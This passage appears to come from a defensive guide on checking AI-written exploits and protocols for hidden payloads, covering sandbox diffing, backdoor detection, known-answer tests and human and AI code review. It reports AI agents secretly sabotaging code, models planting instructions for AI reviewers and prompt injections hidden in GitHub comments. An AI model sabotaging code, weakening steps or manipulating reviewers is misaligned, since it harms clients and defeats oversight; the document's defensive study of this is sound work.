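The tester needs something to compare a sandbox record with before deciding whether anything the exploit did is suspicious. The permitted-effects list is the obvious choice. The tester can also compare the exploit's behaviour with that of a trusted public exploit for the same flaw, versions that other models wrote, and a cut-down copy of the exploit itself. Such comparisons, known as behavioural diffing, are good at exposing a payload that does something extra. A weakened step may add no extra behaviour, so the tester also needs known-answer tests.

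### The record against the list

To check the exploit from the test-server example, the tester takes each event in the record and looks for an entry on the list that allows it. Any event without such an entry is a finding. The sample record had three findings: the decoy key, the domain lookup and the outside connection.

A real record is much longer than that sample, partly because Python opens many of its own files when it starts. The tester can run an empty Python script in the same sandbox and remove the events it produces from the exploit's record. The remaining events should be few enough to check line by line. The number of times each event occurs also matters. The list allows the server to connect to port 9001 once, so a second connection is a finding even if it goes to the right address and port.

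The tester should then look for entries on the list that match no event. If nothing connected to port 9001, the exploit has failed. If the exploit never wrote to run.log, it doesn't need permission to write there, and removing the entry leaves fewer permitted actions that a payload could use.

This comparison is only as good as the list, but comparing several runs of the same program with one another doesn't require a list. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program for anyone who knows the right input. The tool generates thousands of inputs, matches each with a similar earlier one, and compares the system calls that the two produce. For example, a login program should respond to every wrong password in much the same way. If one wrong password starts a command shell, the tool reports it.

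The tool found each of the 17 backdoors in the test set at least once, and succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. In the other 24, it never tried an input that set off the backdoor, so none of the failures came from the comparison itself. It did not find a backdoor in a Belkin router in ten runs with standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten when Kokkonis and colleagues started with simple web requests aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. An analyst had to check about seven reports per program, at roughly two minutes each.

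A tester can do a simple version of this by hand. They change the server's address, port and replies one at a time, and check that the record changes only where the new value should make a difference.

### A trusted public exploit for the same flaw

If another program already does the same job, the tester can give both programs the same inputs and compare their behaviour. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls this a differential oracle. For the test server, the tester restores the virtual machines to a saved state, runs a trusted public exploit and records its behaviour, then repeats the process with the model's exploit. File names and process numbers will differ even if the exploits behave alike, so the tester matches events by purpose, such as the request that triggers the flaw or the connection back.

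If the tester rejected the exploit with the callback and the model wrote another that stays within the list, the comparison might look like this.

| | Public exploit | Model's exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to port 8080 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest request | 610 bytes | 9,400 bytes |
| Shells started on the server | 1 | 1 |
| Connections to port 9001 | 1 | 1 |
| Files changed on the server | None | None |

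The extra request fetches the application's version number, which is a sensible precaution. The size of the other request is harder to explain. The first comparison missed it because the list allows connections to port 8080 without limiting how much the exploit may send. The tester now has a reason to read the captured request, which might contain padding that the exploit needs, or the tester's own settings and keys. On a real job, those settings and keys would end up on a client's server.

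The public exploit has to be genuine, and many are not. In December 2025, the React team and Vercel disclosed React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web software React that Lachlan Davidson had reported to Meta a few days earlier. The security company VulnCheck (2025) reviewed exploits for it on GitHub by hand, and within a week had approved 128 and blocked 127. It described the first wave as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Davidson (2025) wrote in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that some publications and vulnerability catalogues had referred to exploits that were not genuine. The first genuine public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the disclosure. A tester would therefore have had no genuine public exploit to compare the code with on the first day, and a poor chance of picking one at random for some time afterwards.

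An earlier version of the same program can also serve as a reference. If the tester has already checked an exploit and then asks the model for a small change, the record of the new version's behaviour should differ from the old one only where the change requires it. The tester should compare how long each step takes as well as what it does, because an unexplained delay led to the discovery of one of the best-known backdoors of recent years.

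XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a programmer, noticed that logging in to a machine over SSH, the standard method of remote login, was using a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login took 0.299 seconds before the latest XZ release and 0.807 seconds after it. He traced the delay to malicious code in XZ's compression library (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The SSH server does not use that library itself, but several Linux distributions had modified the server so that it loaded the library indirectly.

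Freund then made a similar comparison, recording the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive and looking for the point where the two recordings diverged. The backdoor had redirected a function that the server used when checking login keys. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools and when Freund started the server in an unusual way, so the comparison worked only under conditions that let the backdoor activate.

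The backdoor was found before most Linux users had received the affected versions, but luck played a large part. The delay came from one slow step, a search of the program's memory, and a faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed. A normal running time is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is clean, but a consistent half-second delay should be investigated.

### Compiled files and the compiler

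Part of the XZ backdoor was in the project's release archives but not in its public repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository could not have seen the line that started the attack. Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed it. A tester has a similar problem if a model delivers a compiled file along with source code, because the two may not match. The tester can solve this by rebuilding the file from the source and using the new copy.

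Rebuilding the file depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and the compiler may be malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such an attack in a 1984 lecture. He altered a C compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. A second alteration made the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, and they would still appear in every new copy. Another group at Bell Labs used the altered compiler and never noticed.

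*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect this with a second compiler, an idea Henry Spencer had proposed in 1998. In the procedure below, A is the suspect compiler and T is the second one.

1. Compile A's source code with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the process is not repeatable and has to be fixed first.
2. Compile A's source code with T. This produces a new compiler, B. Its machine instructions differ from A's because T generated them, but if A matches its source code, B should behave exactly as A does.
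3. Compile A's source code with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden alteration, A and B behave identically, so they should produce identical files from the same source. If A does have one, the file from step 3 should lack it, because A was not used to make that file. T only has to be free of a payload that would affect A's source code in the same way. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger gcc as T.

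A match shows that the compiled program corresponds to its source code, but the source code could still be malicious. Double-compiling would therefore not have exposed the XZ backdoor if the reviewer had started from the released archive, which contained all of it. Few testers will need the full procedure, especially for a Python script with no compiled files. But the procedure shows that one imperfect tool can check another if the two do not share the same fault. The next comparison relies on the same condition, which is less certain to hold for AI models.

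### Versions written by other models

With approval from two other developers, the tester sends the same request and list to a model from each. None of the models should see the others' work. The tester then runs all three exploits against the same servers. If only one exploit reads a certain file, that is a finding. If all three read it, exploiting the flaw probably requires it, but the tester should confirm this before adding the file to the list.

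Engineers have long used a similar method, called N-version programming, to guard against bugs. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If each program failed independently on one input in a thousand, two particular programs would fail together on one in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million random ones. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with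 the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

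Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, two or more failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in programs from several agents and in all three programming languages.

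Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But in some groups the programs made the same mistake, and those groups failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results across 224 programming problems and twelve models. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Voting among five programs gained 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording a request to the same model is a poor substitute for using a different model.

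It is unclear whether better models will reduce this problem. In their programming study, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But on multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The programming study is closer to a tester's situation, but it used mostly small or older models.

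All of these studies measured unintentional mistakes, not hidden payloads. Several models may misunderstand the same geometry problem because it is hard, but they are very unlikely to add a connection to the same outside address by accident. Correlated errors are therefore less of a worry for callbacks and credential theft than for steps that don't work. All three models may get such a step wrong in the same way and appear to confirm one another. The models may also choose the same malicious package.

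Models could share aims as well as mistakes, particularly if they come from one developer. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so agreement between them would be very weak evidence. Using models from different developers reduces this risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

The tester should also investigate each disagreement instead of settling it by a vote. If two exploits report that a server is safe but a third opens a shell on it, the server is vulnerable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models gave the right answer 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

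### Removing parts until only the requested function is left

A hidden payload usually isn't needed for the exploit to work, so the tester can remove parts of the exploit one after another and check whether it still does what the user requested. The technique comes from debugging, where programmers use it to find which part of a large input makes a program crash. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes an automatic method called delta debugging.

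The method splits the input into large pieces and tries each piece alone, then tries the whole input with each piece left out. If a smaller version still causes the crash, it continues with that version. Otherwise, it splits the input into smaller pieces and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the crash disappear. In a case study on the Mozilla web browser in Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the method took 139 automated test runs to reduce 896 lines of a web page to the one line responsible for a crash, and 95 user actions to three.

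According to the project's page at Saarland University, the method needs only an automated test that checks whether the expected result is present. For the test-server exploit, the test could check that the script opens a shell on the vulnerable server, reports failure on the repaired one, writes its log, and closes port 9001 when it finishes. A tool then removes lines or functions, restores the virtual machines and runs the test again. At one minute per run, 139 runs would take a little over two hours.

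Suppose a tool removes the lines that an exploit works without, cutting a 120-line script to 45 lines. The tester then reads the 75 removed lines. Most will probably be comments, messages to the user and checks for bad input, but a payload would be among them too. This works even if the payload is dormant, because the tool removes it without anyone having to guess what would trigger it.

Reduction can also remove useful code. If the test never enters a wrong address, the tool may delete the check that stops the exploit from attacking the wrong machine. The tester should add checks for such safeguards to the test before reduction and restore any other useful lines by hand afterwards. Partly reduced versions of an exploit can behave unpredictably, so the tester should run all of them in the sandbox. The method also cannot detect a weakened step if the exploit never worked, because there is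 no working behaviour for the reduction to preserve.

### Known-answer tests

Suppose the tester asks for a vulnerability checker, a program that reports whether a server has the flaw without breaking in. A weakened checker might report that every server is safe. It would make no forbidden connections, and its record could look perfect.

The tester runs the checker on one server known to be vulnerable and one known to be repaired. Both are necessary because a checker that always reports "safe", or always reports "vulnerable", would still be right about one of them. A checker that gets both right can at least tell these two servers apart.

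A detection tool that works on some servers may still fail on others. In 2014 many organisations were looking for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. Adrian Hayter, a penetration tester, examined 15 tools for detecting it and found that most had bugs that could make a vulnerable server look safe, according to SC Magazine's *Most Heartbleed detection tools have bugs of their own, firm finds*. The tools had trouble with servers that did not support certain encryption settings or were slow to reply. Testing against a single server would probably not have revealed this. Anyone checking such a tool should therefore vary the vulnerable server's settings and include those the client uses.

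Network faults can produce the same wrong answer. David Chan, a security engineer at Mozilla, warned that a Heartbleed check could miss a vulnerable server if a message got lost, and advised repeating the test.

The tester also has to build the test servers without the model's help. Many of the false React2Shell exploits worked only if a website's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. An exploit like this would have worked on a server set up according to its own instructions but failed on an ordinary vulnerable site, and Davidson feared that people would conclude that such sites were safe. Testing on a standard installation of the vulnerable version from the vendor avoids this mistake.

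A model with advance information about the test cases could write a checker that works only on those cases. The tester should withhold some cases from the model and make them look like the client's servers. Running the checker on a known vulnerable machine on the day of the job, from the same computer and network, also helps detect anything that has changed since the earlier test.

### Payloads that the comparisons miss

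Most testers will think to list files and connections, but they may forget to list effects such as using up memory or slowing down the server for other users. Metasploit's required declarations include a category for exploits that make a resource unavailable. If the public exploit has the same effect, that suggests the effect is hard to avoid when exploiting this flaw, but the server's owner still has to agree to it.

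A payload may also use a connection the exploit is allowed to make, as in the oversized request above. Comparing the sizes and contents of requests can reveal this, unless the exploit encrypts what it sends. The tester can ask for an exploit that sends plain text during testing or uses an encryption key the tester supplies. They can also limit the size of a request to slightly more than the public exploit needs.

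A payload is harder to find if the same lines also perform the requested function. Removing them breaks the exploit, so reduction will leave them in place. But the remaining program will be much shorter, so a person can read it more carefully. The tester can also have someone else, or a model from another developer, write those lines again from the vendor's description of the flaw.

Behaviour that varies between runs makes comparison harder. Some exploits depend on where the target program is in memory and might work only seven times out of ten, so a single run of each version is weak evidence. The tester can fix the sources of variation that can be controlled, such as the clock and any random numbers the exploit uses, then run each version 20 times and compare the ranges of behaviour. Wheeler treats uncontrolled variation in compilers as a defect in its own right because it hides other problems.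 The same rule is sensible for exploits if the variation comes from the exploit and not the target.

A new flaw may have no public exploit to compare the code with, and models asked to write independent versions may all fail. The tester can still use the list, the reduced copy and the known-answer tests. A trusted exploit for an older flaw of the same type can also show roughly what is normal, such as how many requests it takes to open a shell.

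### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether that program would ever do something forbidden. This follows from a theorem the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, that no general method can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

No tool can tell, for every program, whether it will ever contact an address outside the list. If one could, someone could take any program that makes no connections and add a last line that contacts such an address. The new program would make the connection only if the original finished, so the tool would reveal whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

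However, the theorem applies only to a method that must give a correct yes or no for every possible program. A tester has one program to check, and can reject it for being too complicated. They will sometimes reject a harmless exploit this way and have to ask for a simpler one.

Many short exploits are simple enough to check completely. Suppose a script repeats each loop a fixed number of times, never generates or downloads more code, and makes three yes-or-no decisions, all outside the loops. It can take at most eight paths from start to finish, and a reviewer can follow them all. Twenty such decisions could create more than a million paths, which is another reason to keep the program small.

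Even a short program can be hard to analyse. Ten lines of code could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in number theory and make a connection only after finding one, and nobody could say whether that would ever happen. But an exploit for a web server doesn't need such a search, so the tester can reject code that contains one without settling the conjecture.

The theorem also does not prevent the tester from controlling a program while it runs. A firewall can block a connection to a forbidden address when the exploit attempts it, so the tester does not have to predict whether the exploit will ever do so.

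## Expert review of the code

A payload that never acts during a test leaves nothing in the sandbox record, but its instructions are still in the code, where an expert may find them. An expert can also judge whether the exploit requires everything the code does. In experiments, many reviewers have missed flaws that researchers planted, though reviewers did much better when they knew what kind of problem to look for.

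Someone other than the tester who requested the exploit should review it, because the tester wants it to work. Along with the code, the reviewer needs the request, the list of permitted effects and the vendor's description of the flaw. If the tester has already cut the exploit down to the lines it needs, the reviewer can read those first and the removed lines afterwards.

### How to read an exploit

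A program can affect things outside itself only through requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or make a connection. Any useful backdoor therefore has to make such requests, as Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli point out in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). The reviewer should start with the code that makes these requests. A text search will find most of it in the test-server exploit, which is a Python script.

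| Contact with the outside | Python names to search for | What the request explains |
|---|---|---|
| Network | `socket`, `urllib`, `http.client` | One connection to the server and one back from it |
| Files | `open`, `pathlib`, `shutil` | Writing run.log |
| Credentials | `os.environ`, `keyring`, folders such as `.ssh` | Nothing |
| Other programs | `subprocess`, `os.system`, `ctypes` | Nothing |
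| Code created during the run | `eval`, `exec`, `importlib`, `pickle` | Nothing |

The search gives the reviewer somewhere to start but will not find everything, because a program can reach the same functions under other names. The reviewer still has to read every line, and should reject an exploit that builds new code as it runs.

At each of these places, the reviewer asks which requested function needs the operation and where its values come from. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the company Quesma that shows why both questions matter. The testers added backdoors to ordinary server programs, compiled the programs, and asked AI models to find the backdoors.

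Claude Opus 4.5 found one of the backdoors, in a web server, within five minutes, using steps that a human reviewer can also follow. It first searched the program for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions that the program's libraries used, and saw that one library could run shell commands. It traced that ability to a single function, which took its commands from an undocumented part of a web request. Finally, it checked that the rest of the program called this function.

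Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a different server because it never checked where a command came from. It found the exact line that started a shell but treated it as the program's normal way of running scripts. The command came from a message that anyone on the network could send. In the test-server exploit, the reviewer should be able to trace the address in each connection back to what the tester typed when starting the script.

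The commands the exploit sends to the server form a second program. Python treats them as plain text, so a search for Python's network functions will not reveal what the commands do. The reviewer has to read them separately and compare them with the part of the list that covers the server.

The reviewer should decode any encoded data without running it, then compare the result with the model's description. Base64 text takes seconds to decode, but machine instructions are harder, so the reviewer should work from their source code where possible. If the decoded data contains another encoded layer, or something that nobody can explain, the reviewer should reject the exploit.

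The reviewer next reads the build and installation files, and has to use the copies that will actually run. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and replaced the official packages with versions containing backdoors. Logging in to the altered vsFTPd with ":)" as the user name opened a command line with full control of the machine.

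No reviewer can read all of a very large package for one exploit. If the team has already checked an earlier version, LILY, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, can narrow the reading to what changed. It runs the new version on generated inputs for ten minutes. It reports an input only if the resulting system calls are unusual for the new version and did not occur when the old version received the same input.

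In tests on 13 open-source projects, LILY detected an average of 90% of backdoors in single changes and 83% in whole releases, though the single-change test had only 13 backdoors. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless changes and 4.3% of harmless releases. Even when a release changed millions of lines, LILY left reviewers fewer than a dozen to read. LILY needs an older version of the code for comparison, so it can help with an exploit's dependencies but not with a newly written exploit.

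The reviewer should read the model's comments and explanations last, because a confident explanation can lead people to drop a correct suspicion. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a reviewer worried that some code would leak sensitive data, but no one acted on the concern after the developer said the design was deliberate.

### How well people find planted flaws

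Most experiments on security review have used ordinary mistakes, not hidden payloads. In a 2013 study, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

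In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of Java. One group's code had an SQL injection flaw, a textbook weakness that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other group's code accepted negative numbers where it should have rejected them. Both flaws came from failing to check user input, but only SQL injection follows a pattern that programmers learn to recognise.

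*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether instructions help reviewers find security flaws. Its 150 participants reviewed code with two such flaws: it wrote sensitive data to a log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The researchers told 117 participants to look for security problems and gave the other 33 no special instructions.

| Experiment | Told to look for security problems? | Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it |
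|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | No | SQL injection | 80 | 65% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | No | Negative numbers accepted | 66 | 21% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | No | Sensitive data in a log | 33 | 3% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | No | Outdated password protection | 33 | 21% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Sensitive data in a log | 117 | 46% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Outdated password protection | 117 | 62% |

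The instruction made a large difference, but checklists did not, even one the researchers wrote specifically for the two flaws. Reviewers who spent longer on the code were more likely to notice the sensitive data in the log, and those interrupted for longer were less likely to.

Reviewers can also miss a vulnerability after being told that one exists. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again if they had missed it. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw. Sixty of the 146 participants never found the flaw in their code.

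A hidden payload has no textbook pattern, so it is more like the negative numbers than the SQL injection. It would be sensible to tell the reviewer to assume that the exploit contains one function nobody requested, and to find it. The researchers tested checklists of mistakes to look for. The permitted-effects list instead states what the code may do, and nobody seems to have measured whether such a list improves human review.

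The closest human test of hidden payloads is *Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye and colleagues, 2026). Developers worked with one of four frontier models, each with a secret second task. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 107 developers spent five hours building an online shop while the AI agent tried to send made-up personal data to an outside address. Although 86% of them reported a security-related background, 94% failed to catch the sabotage. In one version of the experiment, an AI monitor displayed security warnings. Daniel Vaughan's *Coding with the Enemy* (2026) reports that 56% still accepted the code after the monitor flagged the malicious step.

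These developers were mainly building something rather than looking for sabotage, so the result is a better guide to what happens when a tester skims an exploit before using it than to what a dedicated reviewer would find. It resembles the finding that 3% of uninstructed reviewers noticed the sensitive data in the log. The 56% figure is more worrying because those developers were shown a specific warning.

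Reading the code is probably least effective against weakened steps. In Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, neither frontier models nor people assisted by a model reliably caught the sabotage when given sabotaged versions of nine machine-learning research projects. A known-answer test is a better defence against weakened steps.

### How well AI reviewers do

An AI reviewer can read every exploit a firm receives, at little cost. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for 26 models on 33 tasks, some of which used clean programs to measure false alarms. A model got credit for a backdoor only if it identified the backdoor and gave its location. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms.

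Zero false alarms is limited evidence, because the clean programs were only part of a small set. Grabowski and colleagues found false reports 28% of the time across the models. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, produced a detailed description of a backdoor that did not exist. The planted backdoors were also fairly obvious, and a skilled human analyst could have spotted them.

However, compiled programs are much harder to read than source code, and the newest models in the visible results date from early 2026. The best score in those results was more than double that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released less than a year earlier. Current models would probably do considerably better with readable source code.

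False alarms matter because payloads are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one exploit in a thousand contains a hidden payload. A reviewer with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates would flag about 170 of every thousand exploits, and on average fewer than one of those flagged would contain a payload. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, makes the same argument about AI reports of vulnerabilities and recommends asking the model for evidence that ordinary software can check.

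A tester can adapt this to hidden payloads. The AI reviewer has to name the suspicious line and the condition under which it acts, and the tester creates that condition in the sandbox. If the predicted connection appears, the finding is real. If it does not, a person still has to read the line, because the model may have found a real payload but identified the wrong trigger. A firm with ten exploits a month would have few enough findings to check this way, even at a 17% false-alarm rate, but a company scanning all its software would have too many.

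In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested AI reviewers on source code by planting 208 attacks in ten real projects, most of them in Python. They tried six combinations of reviewing tool and model. When the whole attack arrived as one change, the reviewers detected 42–79% of attacks. When the attack was mixed with genuine work and the description seemed to account for both, detection was 10 to 18 percentage points lower than for the same attack in separate pieces. When the AI had to read the attack and 24 harmless changes at once, it detected only 16–22% of attacks.

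The obvious countermeasure is to give the AI reviewer one file or function at a time, with its stated purpose, and to ask about the complete program separately. *PRWeaver* gives no false-alarm rate, so a reviewer that detected 79% may also have flagged a lot of harmless code. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles Opus 4.6's mistake, an AI reviewer correctly described two changes that together weakened a login system, but dismissed them as deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience.

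AI reviewers also give too much weight to how the author describes the code. Melo and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions for about 1,000 code changes that reintroduced real, previously fixed vulnerabilities. Eight AI reviewers often reached different verdicts on the same code when only the description changed. GLM-5 rejected, under other descriptions, over 80% of the changes it wrongly approved under the description that misled it most often. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were harder to mislead.

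Comments in the code can have a similar effect, though the evidence conflicts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study in which hiding unverifiable comments from the AI reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them. It also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Removing comments takes almost no effort, so a tester may as well do it.

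The text under review can contain instructions to the AI reviewer, as Mythos 5's did in July. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* reports that more than half of the 43 attacks it found in GitHub's issues and proposed changes targeted the AI agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tests. The instructions were in comments that GitHub does not display, so the agent could read them but the maintainer could not see them. When the researchers tried the attacks on five models, one small, fast model followed 19% of them. After the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model followed any of the attacks.

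Instructions to an AI reviewer can also be in text that the program needs, so the tester cannot simply remove them. The AI reviewer should therefore have no credentials, no network access and no power to approve anything. A human reviewer should open the raw files in an editor that shows invisible characters. Any text addressed to a reviewer is a reason to reject the exploit, because no exploit needs such text.

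### Estimating what the reviewers missed

When two people review the same exploit separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 6 behaviours that the request does not explain, the second finds 5, and 3 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 3 of the first reviewer's 6, which suggests a success rate of about half. If 5 findings are about half of what is there, the total is about 10. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ behaviours and have *m* in common, the estimated total is:

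*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

Together the reviewers found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different behaviours, so about 2 remain unseen.

With such small numbers, the estimate is very rough. If the reviewers had agreed on only 2 behaviours, the estimated total would be 15, with 6 unseen. If they had agreed on 4, it would be 7.5, with almost none unseen. A standard correction for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, changes the original estimate to 9.5, plus or minus about 3.5, so anywhere from zero to five unseen behaviours is plausible.

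The method also assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to find, which is false if someone deliberately hid some of them. Suppose the exploit contains 10 ordinary unexplained behaviours, of which the first reviewer finds 60% and the second 50%. On average they will find 6 and 5, with 3 in common, and the estimate will be 10. If the exploit also contains four behaviours hidden too well for either reviewer to find, the reviewers' lists do not change, so the estimate is still 10, but the true total is 14.

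The error is smaller if the reviewers have some chance of finding the hidden behaviours. If each reviewer finds each of the four 10% of the time, the average numbers of findings rise to 6.4 and 5.4, with 3.04 in common. The estimate becomes about 11.4, still well below the actual 14. Both reviewers tend to find the easy behaviours, which increases the overlap and makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

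Shared blind spots lower the estimate in the same way. The findings of two reviewers with the same training, or of two runs of one AI model, will overlap too much. If the reviewers divide the work, with one reading the network code and the other the file handling, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Each reviewer should read all the code without seeing the other's notes.

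Reviewers therefore have good reason to keep looking if the estimate is high, but a low estimate alone doesn't justify stopping. Eight unexplained behaviours are too many for a short exploit, so the tester should ask the model for a simpler version before anyone tries to explain them all.

### Why reviewers miss payloads

Long programs are harder to review partly because people get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that requires a person to approve five actions with one that requires hundreds of approvals. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is approving out of habit and may approve a malicious one. More requests for approval can therefore make a system less safe. A firm should run automatic checks first, so that people read only the exploits that pass, and should keep review sessions short and free of interruptions.

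Reviewers of ordinary software can question anything that looks odd, but an exploit may legitimately need a message with the wrong length or a number that has meaning only in the program under attack. The reviewer should ask what each strange value is for, then have the tester change it in the sandbox. If the exploit works just as well with a different value, somebody needs to explain why the original was there.

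A payload may also be spread over several files. According to Melo and colleagues, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul and colleagues, 2021) found that vulnerabilities get harder to spot as a change covers more files and folders. At least one person should therefore read the whole program and trace each value it sends off the machine back to its source, even across files. Asking the model for a single file is easier still.

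Review is hardest when the reviewer knows less than the model that wrote the code. A frontier model may use an exploitation technique that the reviewer has never seen, and many participants in both of Braz's experiments blamed a lack of knowledge for missing a flaw. A reviewer needs to be able to explain what each part of the exploit does and why it is necessary, but doesn't need to be able to write it. If the reviewer can't explain it, the firm can find a specialist or ask the model for a better-known technique. If nobody on the team can explain the exploit, it should go back to the model even if it works.

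### Whether people can review everything

Some people regard human review as the strongest barrier, and they can cite the case of the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code. Human reviewers can also notice when a request makes no sense, and they do not share a model's training or its possible aims.

The main objection to expert review is that there is far too much code to read. If each of Project Glasswing's 129,000 vulnerabilities needed an exploit, and two people spent two hours reading each exploit, the work would take 516,000 hours, or roughly 300 working years. Reviewers working at that pace would also get tired, and the experiments suggest that even rested reviewers miss a lot.

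Reading the code can reveal a dormant payload that neither the sandbox runs nor the removal of parts exposed, so human review is most worthwhile for the exploits that could do the most damage. But it can't be called the strongest barrier. The maintainer's refusal depended on one person's judgement on one occasion, whereas a firewall that blocks a callback works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

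Firms can also reduce the amount of new code that reviewers must read. Many exploits need the same routine parts, such as opening a connection, keeping a log and cleaning up afterwards. Experts can review one version of those parts thoroughly and record its cryptographic hash. The firm can then require the model to leave those parts unchanged and write only the code that triggers the flaw, which for a simple web exploit may be 20 or 30 lines.

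## Checking laboratory protocols

The only hidden payload that a written protocol can carry is a weakened step, which is harder to find in a protocol than in an exploit. A tester can restore a virtual machine and run an exploit again a minute later, but a biologist needs fresh materials and often several days to repeat a protocol. Biologists therefore have to do most of their checking on paper and design the few runs they can do so that the results would reveal a fault.

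### Why a failed experiment is weak evidence

Protein purification is a routine example. A laboratory grows bacteria that make the protein, breaks the cells open, and passes the mixture through a column of material that the protein sticks to. It then washes away everything else, releases the protein, and measures how much there is. One round can easily take three days. At that rate, the 300 runs that take five hours in a sandbox would take almost two and a half years.

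The runs would also differ from one another. Bacteria grow at different speeds, enzymes lose activity in storage, and no two people pipette identically. Vague wording in protocols adds to the variation. According to *EXACT2*, a scheme for describing biomedical protocols in a form that computers can process, "overnight" means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, so the extra six hours could in principle produce 64 times as many cells. If a purification then yields half the expected protein, the yield alone won't show whether the cause was an old enzyme, a longer incubation or a wrong salt concentration in the protocol.

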